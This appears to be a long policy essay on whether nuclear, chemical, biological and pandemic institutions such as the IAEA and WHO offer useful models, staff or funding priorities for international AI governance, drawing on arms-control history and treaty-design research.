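Nuclear comparisons may also encourage secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and other scientists expected it much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The rules even misled the military. One January 1946 war plan assumed a supply of 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

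Fortune (2025) reported that a US congressional commission had proposed a "Manhattan Project-style" effort to build AI with superhuman intelligence, and that the energy secretary had made a similar comparison. It also covered a paper, co-written by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, which warned that such a push could provoke hostile countermeasures. *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea*, from the Indian think tank ORF, warns that the comparison invites officials to repeat the secrecy of the nuclear age. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, warns of a return to the all-or-nothing thinking behind the arms race. But these are objections to copying the bomb project. People who call for an international inspectorate want governments to reveal more, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for the Manhattan Project analogy.

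A more serious charge is that these models can give false assurance. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. The report admitted that a skilled state could undo this, and other scientists attacked the idea soon after publication. Denaturing never worked as hoped. If governments had adopted the plan, the international authority it proposed might have distributed dangerous fuel around the world, believing it was safe.

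Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked towards a bomb in buildings it had not declared. In Lawfare, Akash Wasil points to the difficulties the IAEA and OPCW have had in Iran, Syria and Russia, and argues that any plan for an AI agency must account for them. An AI inspectorate could approve a company's data centre while a stolen copy of the company's model ran in another country. Governments that trusted the approval might then take fewer precautions than they would with no inspectorate.

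A final objection is that a nuclear template takes attention away from better designs. Baruch spent much of the negotiation arguing over the veto, which Acheson and others considered irrelevant because a country that broke the treaty would face the threat of war whatever the voting rules were. The AI Frontiers article argues that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical solutions, and recommends bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis also suggest an FDA-style system of staged release, and an international scientific body like the climate panel. Klyman and Piliero prefer to restrain conduct where nobody can contain the technology, as Presidents Obama and Xi did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

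There is little sign so far that the nuclear model has crowded out other approaches. Since calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023, governments have created a network of AI safety institutes, an enforcement office in Brussels and a UN scientific panel much like the one Afina and Lewis wanted, but no nuclear-style inspectorate.

### What nuclear history offers without a close fit

In a review, Hatz replies to the critics that nuclear history can help AI researchers even where the analogy is poor. Some researchers borrow concepts from it. For example, Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and a co-author adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from seizing sole control of superintelligence by threatening to attack the AI infrastructure it needs. Another group combined theories of arms races with models of patent races and found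 that spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Other researchers draw warnings from nuclear history, and for that purpose the differences between nuclear technology and AI may even be what makes the history useful. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of wartime Los Alamos, and rivals would be close behind. The 1946 proposals for international control also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and at least one recent paper has revived the Acheson-Lilienthal version for AI.

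The critics objected to using nuclear institutions as a blueprint, so Hatz's answer does not rebut most of their argument. The method also favoured a positive result. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth. Authors who study nuclear history closely to draw lessons for AI are likely to think the comparison useful. Hatz also left out works that argue for extending existing agreements or laws to particular uses of AI, such as weapons, so the review gives little guidance on whether a working institution could take on a new task.

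The reply gives a funder more reason to support scholarship than institutions. The exception is research on domestic safety rules, which Hatz finds quite optimistic. That research draws on practices that nuclear regulators still use, such as incident reporting and requiring operators to prove that their risks are below a set threshold. People who run these systems can explain how they work in practice, including details nobody wrote down.

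The critics' own work is some evidence that people with nuclear expertise are useful for governing AI. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear playbook but want the United States and China to share an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a long record in nuclear verification. Lewis, Stewart and Korda all came to AI from work on nuclear weapons, and they could say exactly where safeguards would break down because they knew how safeguards work. This expertise is a real benefit of nuclear funding, but it came from research posts, which cost far less than an inspectorate.

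## The case for putting the money into AI governance directly

A funder can accept that nuclear and pandemic capacity would be of some use for AI without thinking that this justifies paying for it. A funder who wants AI to go well can pay for AI governance directly, for instance by hiring staff for an AI safety institute or supporting research on how to inspect a data centre. This argument holds as long as a dollar spent on AI governance does more to make AI go well than a dollar spent on reactor inspectors, regardless of how uranium and software differ.

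Most people who favour funding AI governance directly are writing about which catastrophic risks deserve priority if transformative AI is only a few years away. One example is *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published in March 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by 2030. It also thought there was a window to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, so it moved its effort to AI and planned little or no new research on other careers. It admitted that this would leave other fields more neglected, and suggested that others could offer careers advice on nuclear security or biosecurity.

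Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises on charitable giving, has put a rough number on the same preference. He has favoured giving nuclear work that makes no use of AI less than 1 per cent of what he would add to spending on AI. He argues that the risks from AI are larger and more likely in the near term, that people can do more to reduce them, and that fewer people are trying.

Neither 80,000 Hours nor Shulman discusses inspectorates or disease surveillance as preparation for AI. Nobody seems to have made that argument in detail, so it has to be reconstructed from what they and others say about priorities in general.

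### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a grant is the best alternative use of the money. Suppose a foundation has $1 million and two proposals. One would train nuclear inspectors to weigh uranium cylinders, check seals and negotiate access to sensitive sites. Perhaps a third of that training would be useful for AI. The other would pay a team to work out how inspectors could examine a data centre without learning a company's secrets. All of that money would go to AI governance, and the foundation could choose whichever part of it most needed work.

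A funder who wants nuclear expertise for AI governance can get it without paying for nuclear inspections. For example, a foundation could hire a retired inspector for its data-centre team and leave the IAEA's member states to pay for the agency that trained that person. Defenders of the older institutions will find this argument hard to answer, although it works only while somebody else keeps training inspectors. Funding those institutions can still be the better choice if direct funding is blocked. The United States rejects international governance of AI, so nobody can currently fund a worldwide AI inspectorate, whereas the IAEA already has inspectors.

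A foundation that stops funding nuclear work can move the money to AI the same year. But if a foreign ministry cuts its contribution to the WHO, the savings may go to defence or tax cuts instead of AI governance. An official deciding on that contribution should judge its opportunity cost by where the money would actually go.

### Timing

Capacity that matures after the key decisions about AI have been made can do little to improve them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publishers call rough, compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Strategies that take a long time to produce results are less valuable in the earlier scenarios. Forethought's examples are outreach to students and support for politicians in junior offices, who need years to reach more influential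 ones. Training for nuclear or pandemic work has the same weakness. A graduate who joins an inspectorate next year might be leading delegations in 2040, which would be no help if governments settled the main questions about AI in 2029.

Short timelines also make nuclear work less valuable for preventing nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the total chance would be about 26 per cent over thirty years but only 5 per cent over five. Someone who expects AI to transform the problem within five years therefore sees much less danger for today's work to prevent. That expectation could be wrong, since warheads and viruses would still exist after AI arrived. The yearly risk may also change. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because early AI may make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers may be more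 inclined to fight.

The timing argument is much stronger against building new capacity than against keeping what exists, since an inspector with twenty years' experience could start work on AI next month. It also counts against much of the direct spending on AI, because a new international agency or degree course in AI policy would take years to mature too. Forethought thinks detailed plans that rely on techniques people can already use are more valuable if time is short than if it is long. A nuclear laboratory with a working seal might contribute more to such a plan than a university department that has yet to hire its staff.

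### Suspicious convergence

Suppose someone joins a gym because it is next door to their office. A year later they take a job across town, compare the options, and decide that the old gym is also the most convenient for the new office. That could be true, but the city has dozens of gyms and the original reason for choosing this one is gone. A friend would suspect that they simply did not want to switch.

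Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how people choose causes, calls this pattern "surprising and suspicious convergence". It is surprising partly because, with a hundred options and two unrelated purposes, the chance that the same option is best for both is one in a hundred. Most purposes overlap somewhat, which improves the odds, but being outstanding for one purpose often means sacrificing something on the other. An inspectorate that wants to excel at finding hidden plutonium, for example, will hire physicists and buy radiation detectors, neither of which helps much in examining software.

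Governments built nuclear inspectorates and outbreak teams long before anyone needed to govern powerful AI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if funding the same work in the same way were also the best preparation for AI. Lewis's warning about such coincidences does not rule this one out. It also hardly affects the weaker claim that this capacity is useful for AI governance, since things that are good for one purpose are often fairly good for a related one. Few prominent supporters claim more than that. The warning applies better to a grant proposal that presents a department's existing work as a top priority for AI.

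People who work on nuclear or pandemic institutions can honestly overestimate how much their field helps AI governance. Their salaries and grants depend on the field, and they probably joined it because they already thought it important. They know its achievements in detail but may know AI governance only from the outside. Conference organisers ask them to argue for their own work, and people who argue for something often enough tend to believe it. They may also find one plausible benefit to AI governance and stop there, without checking whether another project would do more. But they know things that outsiders don't, so a funder who ignored everyone with a stake would lose much of the best evidence.

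A funder can instead check whether the work has changed. Managers who really wanted a nuclear programme to help with AI would probably give its staff more practice in negotiating access to secret sites and less in measuring uranium. If AI appears in the introduction to a budget request but no line of the budget has changed, the funder has good reason to be sceptical.

It is fair to apply the same check to people who work on AI. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so its decision to concentrate on AI was convenient as well as principled. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a similar dispute within AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and critics see motivated reasoning in his argument.

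### People who cannot be hired in a hurry

Defenders can reply that money does not buy experience at short notice. Forethought's note partly supports them. If AI takes over its own research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects talent to be in shorter supply than funds, because there would be little time to start projects or train researchers. No matter how much it offered, a funder in 2029 could not hire an inspector with fifteen years of experience unless someone had been funding inspections since 2014.

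But according to Forethought, the people in short supply are researchers and policymakers who already understand AI, and it is unclear how many reactor inspectors or epidemiologists could join them after a few months of study. Forethought also raises the possibility of hiring AI systems as researchers, if progress is slow enough that they spend some time at a human level and under human control. Funders could then employ as many as they could afford, all equally skilled, without paying to train them.

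AI researchers of that kind would be less useful in diplomacy. A government that hesitates to admit foreign inspectors is unlikely to be more willing to admit a foreign AI system. The reply is therefore most convincing for people who are valuable because rival governments trust them, provided they are still in their jobs. It supports keeping those people employed, which would cost far less than maintaining every programme they work in.

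### How much money AI governance can use

The case for direct funding also assumes that AI governance could use more money well, which was apparently true in October 2025. That month Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, appealed for more funders and conceded that its share of the field's philanthropy was too large, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. Some groups can take large sums quickly. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, five months after the first. A group like that can expand by buying more publicity, but an organisation that tests models has to find people who can do the testing.

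Much more money may be on its way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in the company. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. When Anthropic went public in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

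Only part of this money would go to AI governance, since donors could equally give to global health or animal welfare. It may also arrive slowly, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and wealthy donors often give little in the early years. Nobody can force the founders to honour their pledge. Still, a tenth of it would be about $11 billion. Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions on AI if time were short.

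If AI governance does attract plenty of funding, each extra dollar there will achieve less, and the funders of nuclear and pandemic work will have less reason to leave. Their money would also be harder to replace in those fields, since other funders are already moving to AI. The exception is money from outside the AI industry. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to stay impartial. A foundation with no stake in AI could be especially useful to the organisations that most resemble an inspectorate, even if the rest of the field is well funded.

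If AI governance had more money than it could use well, additional direct funding would achieve less, so the spillover from funding an inspectorate would have a lower standard to meet. The inspectorate would still be no more useful for AI, and a funder could save the money for later or spend it on something else.

### Work that is worth doing anyway

The simplest reply is that nuclear war and epidemics kill people, so preventing them is worth paying for whatever happens with AI. Shulman's view partly supports this, though he would put most new money elsewhere. He thinks any measure against nuclear war that ranks among the best for future generations would also look tremendous judged by the present lives it saves. He also thinks saving those lives should be most of the reason to pay for it.

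Preventing a nuclear war could also help with AI, even if the inspectors and diplomats who prevented it knew nothing about AI and never worked on it. Shulman describes a war that largely destroys the NATO economies and their chip supply chains, leaving China to dominate the development of AGI, and thinks this would greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship. However, Shulman thinks exceptionally effective ways to reduce the chance of nuclear war are extremely scarce, so this possible benefit doesn't justify funding every nuclear programme.

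People who defend nuclear and pandemic institutions because their work is worth doing anyway concede that any benefit to AI governance is a bonus. A health ministry that pays for disease surveillance to prevent epidemics would do so even without AI. The benefit to AI governance might tip a close decision if it is large enough, but it would not be the main reason. The replies about scarce people and limited room for money do not require this concession. If they are right, even a funder who cares only about AI might have reason to support some nuclear or pandemic work.

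The concession helps defenders because they no longer need to show that nuclear safeguards suit AI, or to predict when transformative AI will arrive. They do have to show that each programme is good at reducing nuclear or pandemic risk, but a funder can judge that on more than seventy years of evidence.

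## Do international institutions learn from one another?

Most claims about using nuclear or pandemic capacity to govern AI are predictions, but governments have been moving designs, tools and staff between international institutions for about eighty years. Political scientists have counted how often this happens. They have had less success showing how often it helps, and the histories of a few treaties are more useful on that question than the statistics.

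### Who designs a new institution

Johnson drew a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations and recorded who helped create each one (*The Making of Global Governance*, chapter 1 of *Organizational Progeny*, 2014). Before 1945, governments created them alone. Staff of existing organisations helped create about 40 per cent of the new ones between 1945 and 1949, and since the 1950s that share has ranged from about 55 to 80 per cent. Across the whole sample it is 65 per cent.

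Johnson counted any involvement by staff in setting up a new body, from merely supplying information to creating it outright. Officials from six UN organisations launched UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV, and governments did little more than approve it. Governments invited staff of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to negotiate alongside them over the International Energy Agency. The 65 per cent figure therefore measures how often experienced staff took part, and is much weaker evidence of how far they got their way.

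These officials can design bodies that work differently from their own organisation. The OECD needs unanimity to act, while the energy agency its staff helped design can act by majority vote. Johnson thinks staff prefer new bodies that governments cannot easily control, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 2002 the Bush administration disliked the panel's reports so much that American diplomats campaigned against its American chair. Their preferred candidate, an Indian economist, won and immediately criticised American environmental policy. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of the book, also stresses that existing organisations shape new ones to their own advantage. A funder who values these officials' experience should also expect some self-interest from them.

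Johnson warns that this finding may not hold where national security is at stake, because governments guard those negotiations closely. Only 13 per cent of the sampled organisations deal with such matters. An AI inspectorate surely would, although a scientific panel on AI might not.

### Copying and tailoring

A trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008 contains annexes listing goods and services covered in Colombia. Canada was also negotiating with Colombia at the time, and someone seems to have pasted in the wrong pages. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, used software to compare the wording of several hundred trade agreements and found that most of them take the majority of their text from earlier ones. At least a hundred take 80 per cent or more of their content from an existing agreement, according to the abstract of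 the final version, which the blog Marginal Revolution (2019) reproduced. They expected the strongest countries to copy because they can insist on their own template, and the weakest because they have few lawyers to draft a new one.

Barbara Koremenos came to almost the opposite conclusion in *(Re)discovering the continent*, arguing that governments tailor each agreement to the problem rather than follow a template. The study used a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve and another recorded its provisions, so that neither could fit its answers to the other's. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements had rules for settling disputes, while about twice as many of the human rights agreements did.

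The two findings can be reconciled. Trade negotiators deal with nearly the same problem every time, so they can usually reuse an old text. Koremenos compared agreements on very different problems and looked at which provisions they contained, regardless of wording. Negotiators can choose carefully which clauses they need and then copy their wording from earlier agreements. For AI, choosing the clauses would be the hard part, because no earlier treaty addresses the same problem.

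Governments also give new work to existing institutions. Koremenos (2008) reports in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* that almost half of all agreements delegate some task to a third party. The most common task is settling disputes, which often goes to an existing court or tribunal. Among disarmament agreements, 63 per cent formally involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

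Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, add that governments negotiating an agreement have usually dealt with each other before. If an earlier agreement between the same countries worked, its design should influence the terms of their next one. This gives some support to the argument from habit, but it concerns countries with a record of successful agreements, and the United States and China have few such agreements on weapons.

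### Staying with what exists

When a new problem appears, governments can use the institution that normally handles such problems, choose among several that might, change an existing one, or create a new one. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal argue that governments consider these options in that order and stop at the first that seems good enough. For example, they turn to the WHO when an unknown virus such as SARS appears. They rarely create new institutions, and are most likely to do so after a breakdown or a major crisis, as they did after the Second World War.

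The evidence comes from case studies of world trade since the nineteenth century, so it may not apply fully to weapons or AI. One case is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, which settled commercial disputes between people of different nationalities. Merchants were asking for such courts by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the Mixed Courts opened in 1876.

The book's *Conclusion* (2013) also reports that when governments cannot tell who will gain most from a new arrangement, they agree to it fairly quickly and then fight over changing it. That is a reason to negotiate about AI early, while the winners are still uncertain, and to expect that the first agreement will need revising. It also suggests that governments will try to extend an existing body to cover AI before they create a new one, even if the existing body is unsuitable.

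### How experts change governments' minds

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who agree on how a problem works and what governments should do about it. In a 1989 article on pollution in the Mediterranean, he found that governments adopted stronger controls where marine scientists and their allies had gained influence in the ministries. Algeria at first saw environmental rules as a way for rich countries to hold back poor ones, but later supported the regional plan.

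In 1992 Emanuel Adler gave a similar account of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s a small group of American strategists argued that two enemies could both be safer if neither could shield itself from the other's missiles. Several later advised the Kennedy administration. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea when President Lyndon Johnson raised it in 1967. Soviet scientists, meanwhile, heard the argument repeatedly at Pugwash and other meetings. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

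In a 1987 article on "nuclear learning", Joseph Nye distinguished between finding a better means to the same goal and rethinking the goal itself. He thought American and Soviet officials had come to share some beliefs, for example about the danger of losing control of their weapons, but still disagreed about which forces deterrence required. Learning of this kind is hard to prove, since officials who sign a treaty may have changed their minds or may only want to spend less on missiles.

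The process that Haas and Adler describe depends on people and takes years, even when it goes well. The argument about missile defence took more than a decade to get from American seminars into a treaty.

### From nuclear plants to chemical plants

The chemical weapons ban is probably the best example of a borrowed design that worked. Its negotiators, who finished in 1992, adopted the system of declarations and inspections used by the IAEA, which had then been operating for thirty-five years. But industry makes too many chemicals for anyone to account for every kilogram, as nuclear inspectors try to do with plutonium, so the negotiators sorted the dangerous chemicals into three lists with different rules for each. From the late 1980s, governments also held trial inspections at chemical plants, so they knew a good deal about how the rules would work before they signed.

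They also added a stronger power, which lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected member has no right to refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting where the inspectors go, a practice called managed access.

No government has ever demanded one of these inspections, perhaps because governments fear accusing another country and finding nothing. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The new system still had a weakness of the old one, because it depended mainly on what governments chose to declare.

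The chemical weapons treaty mainly borrowed from the design of nuclear treaties, which dealt with a similar problem. Chemical weapons, like nuclear ones, need a physical material that inspectors can measure, and armies need tonnes of it. The American chemical industry also supported the treaty, which made inspections of private plants much easier to arrange.

### What Iraq taught the IAEA

Institutions can also learn from their own failures. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq, and they found a large secret uranium enrichment program that the agency had missed. One of Iraq's methods used giant electromagnets, an approach the United States had tried in the 1940s and then abandoned. Routine inspectors had never had to look for such machines, so the agency brought in specialists from national weapons laboratories who could recognize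 them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking only the accuracy of Iraq's declarations, so in 1993 it began developing ways to check that declarations were also complete. It could introduce some changes under its existing agreements, but the rest required new legal powers. In May 1997 its board approved a model text for these, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

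The wiping technique came from laboratories that served nuclear weapons programmes. The Chemical Weapons Convention had borrowed from the IAEA, and the IAEA soon borrowed from the convention. The convention already provided for managed access, and the IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol includes it under the same name.

The reform has worked fairly well where governments allow it. In 2003, samples wiped from surfaces in an Iranian workshop contained traces of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's account of the site. But the protocol is voluntary, and although about 140 countries have brought it into force, Iran has twice stopped applying it. Röhrlich argues more generally in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

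The new text came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, even though the agency already had staff and a budget and was under pressure from a scandal. A body that first had to hire staff would probably have taken longer.

### The biological weapons protocol

Countries tried and failed to give the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention a verification system like the one for chemical weapons. Under the convention, a member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or its allies might hold a veto. In 1992 Russia admitted to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

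By then the members had already asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that several together could be useful, though no single one would be enough. In 1994 the members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which began work the following year.

The chemical treaty was recent, and the new draft looked much like it. Countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, officials from a new agency would visit some of them, and members could demand an investigation if they suspected a violation. Supporters hoped that a government thinking of cheating would no longer be confident of hiding it.

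This plan suited biology badly. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small vial and then sterilise the equipment, so inspectors could not rely on accounting for material as they do with plutonium. The same fermenters make vaccines and weapons, and a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe itself, which a single sample could give away. UN inspectors in Iraq had already found the search hard, even with far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone. It took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Records of its huge purchases of nutrients for growing bacteria were a large part of the evidence.

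Countries in the talks also disagreed about trade. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken Western controls on exports of biological equipment, while Western governments wanted to keep them. In late March 2001 the Hungarian chairman, the diplomat Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with a complete text that proposed compromises on the main disputes. Three months later the new Bush administration had still not announced a position, as Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*.

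Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, and James Leonard, a former ambassador, testified to Congress about the biological weapons protocol on 10 July 2001. Leonard conceded that the protocol had clear imperfections but thought the United States would be safer with it, according to the record published with Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). On 25 July the United States rejected the text in Geneva. Mahley told the negotiating group that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger military and commercial secrets (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He added that an approach that had worked for other kinds of weapons was unworkable for biological ones. The United States would not accept the text "even with changes", according to a news report from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms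 control.

The Ad Hoc Group broke up in August without agreeing even on a report of its work. In December, at a conference to review the convention, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and when the members returned they settled for annual meetings of experts and diplomats. They did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when they created a working group whose subjects included it.

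The two American complaints conflict. An inspector can gain confidence that a laboratory is harmless by seeing more of it, but each extra room or sample puts more secrets at risk. The chemical weapons negotiators had found a compromise that companies and armies could accept, but the United States decided that none existed for biology. Data centres pose the same difficulty, and nobody can tell in advance whether they will resemble the chemical case or the biological one.

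Another article from the Arms Control Association argued that the critics had misunderstood the protocol's aim. In American usage, a treaty is verifiable only if others can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat. The protocol's supporters never claimed it would meet that standard. They wanted to make cheating riskier, and a modest chance of discovery might do that. This defence is reasonable, but it also shows that the negotiators had spent more than six years on a draft without agreeing with Washington on its purpose.

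The borrowed design was only part of the problem. A majority of the countries in the talks seemed satisfied with the draft, and a different American president might have accepted it. But the dispute over exports could have blocked agreement even without the American refusal. The chemical model made the problem worse because it encouraged everyone to judge the protocol as a verification system, the standard it was least able to meet.

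### From ozone to climate

Climate negotiators borrowed from the successful agreements on the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a general agreement to protect the layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries cut first, and a special fund helped the others follow. Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls, and the ozone layer is recovering.

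The climate treaties reused text from the ozone treaties and followed the same sequence, with a general convention in 1992 and binding limits for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Governments that had taken part in the ozone agreement told the others how it handled countries that missed their targets, and this helped persuade them to build a compliance system into Kyoto.

The Kyoto Protocol did not match the results of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far above its limit. World carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly 40 per cent between 1997 and 2012. A few companies had made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas nearly the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments abandoned negotiated national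 limits and let each country set its own.

The ozone treaty did more for the climate by being extended than by being copied. Many of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down too. They used the same fund and many of the same officials, and they dealt with the same industry. Adding one more group of chemicals to the treaty was a much smaller step than copying its structure for coal and oil.

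### Which route has worked best

These cases are few, and people discuss them because they are famous. The large samples are also selective, because they leave out failed attempts. Koremenos studied only agreements that had come into force, which excludes the 2001 protocol, and Johnson's yearbook lists only organisations that governments founded. Designers may make the same mistake, since new international organisations tend to resemble older ones that do similar work, especially those that have survived. But an organisation can survive for decades without achieving much. Counting copied words also doesn't show whether the copying helped. The Canada–Peru agreement might have worked just as well if its drafters had written it from scratch.

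With those reservations, moving people has the best record of the four routes. Weapons specialists helped the IAEA understand what it had found in Iraq, UN officials helped create the climate panel after governments had rejected it, and polio staff helped contain Ebola in Nigeria. Moving people also has an advantage over copying texts, because experienced people can notice when a familiar method does not suit a new problem. But experience does not guarantee success. The biological weapons talks failed despite having plenty of experienced negotiators, including Tóth, who went on to run the CTBTO. Experts take part in nearly every case, successful or not, so it is also hard to tell how much they contribute to any success. Still, a failed transfer of people usually costs some salaries, whereas the failed protocol took up six years of negotiation and left the convention without verification.

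Extending an existing body comes second. It worked for the ozone treaty and for the IAEA's own safeguards, but in both cases the new task was similar to the old one and the members agreed to it. Borrowed tools have also worked well, though usually for institutions that already had permission to use them. The wiping cloths, for example, were of little use to the IAEA where its inspectors could not enter.

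Copying an existing institution's design is the most common proposal for AI, but it has the most uneven record. It succeeded with chemical weapons, where negotiators had something to measure and held trial inspections before they signed. In the biological weapons talks and the Kyoto climate negotiations, governments copied the structure of a successful treaty without the conditions that had made it work. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have better prospects if inspectors first tested their methods in real data centres and experienced inspectors helped decide which parts of the IAEA's design to leave out.

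## Could the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO take on AI?

An existing body can take on AI only if its members agree. Their agreement depends partly on law, because each body's founding text limits what it can do, and each has its own procedure for changing the rules. A rule change can take fifteen months at the WHO and more than 25 years at the IAEA.

### The IAEA

Article II of the IAEA's founding treaty, called its statute, confines the agency's purpose to atomic energy. Article III, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets the agency support peaceful nuclear research, set safety standards and apply safeguards. It also allows safeguards on "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask for them, and a lawyer might try to stretch that clause to cover a treaty on AI. A government that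 objected to this reading could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

Suppose a data centre draws its power from a reactor next door. If the country's safeguards agreement covered the reactor, inspectors could check the fuel but would have no right to inspect the computers.

The IAEA already does AI work that fits its statute. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* describes a meeting on powering data centres with reactors and using AI to improve how reactors run. The agency has also started a research project on computer security for AI systems in nuclear facilities, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The current statute would probably also allow it to write safety standards for AI that helps to run a reactor.

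Inspecting AI companies would require an amendment. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, must first approve the text by two-thirds of those voting. Two-thirds of all members, or 122 of 182, must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures, which often means a vote in parliament. No country has a veto, but the amendment can't take effect if 61 members take no action on it. Once in force, it binds every member, although a member that objects may leave the agency.

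On 1 October 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 members had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have accepted since, bringing the total to 70 in the Dutch government treaty database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list. Forty-one of the acceptances came by the end of 2004 and only 29 in the two decades that followed. At the later pace, the amendment would reach 120 acceptances some time in the 2060s.

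The Board amendment may be an unfair test, since a bigger Board dilutes the influence of the countries already on it. But a second amendment, which the conference approved on the same day, would only let the agency budget for two years at a time. It threatens nobody's seat, yet it was still waiting for acceptances in July 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025). Much of the delay must therefore come from governments that never got round to accepting it. Governments can move faster. The IAEA's *The Amendment of Article VI.A-D of the Statute* records an earlier change to the Board, which the conference approved in 1970 and which was in force by June 1973, when the agency had only about a hundred members. An amendment on AI would attract more attention than either of the 1999 amendments, though some of that attention would be hostile.

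Amending the IAEA's statute would not by itself give inspectors access to data centres. The statute permits the agency to apply safeguards, but countries' obligation to accept them comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a separate agreement that each signs with the agency. AI inspections would likewise need a treaty with limits to check and an agreement with each country, whether the IAEA or a new agency carried them out. Extending the IAEA would avoid the need to set up an organisation, but it would require an amendment as well as negotiating the treaty and the agreements, which is the hardest part.

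### Growing without an amendment

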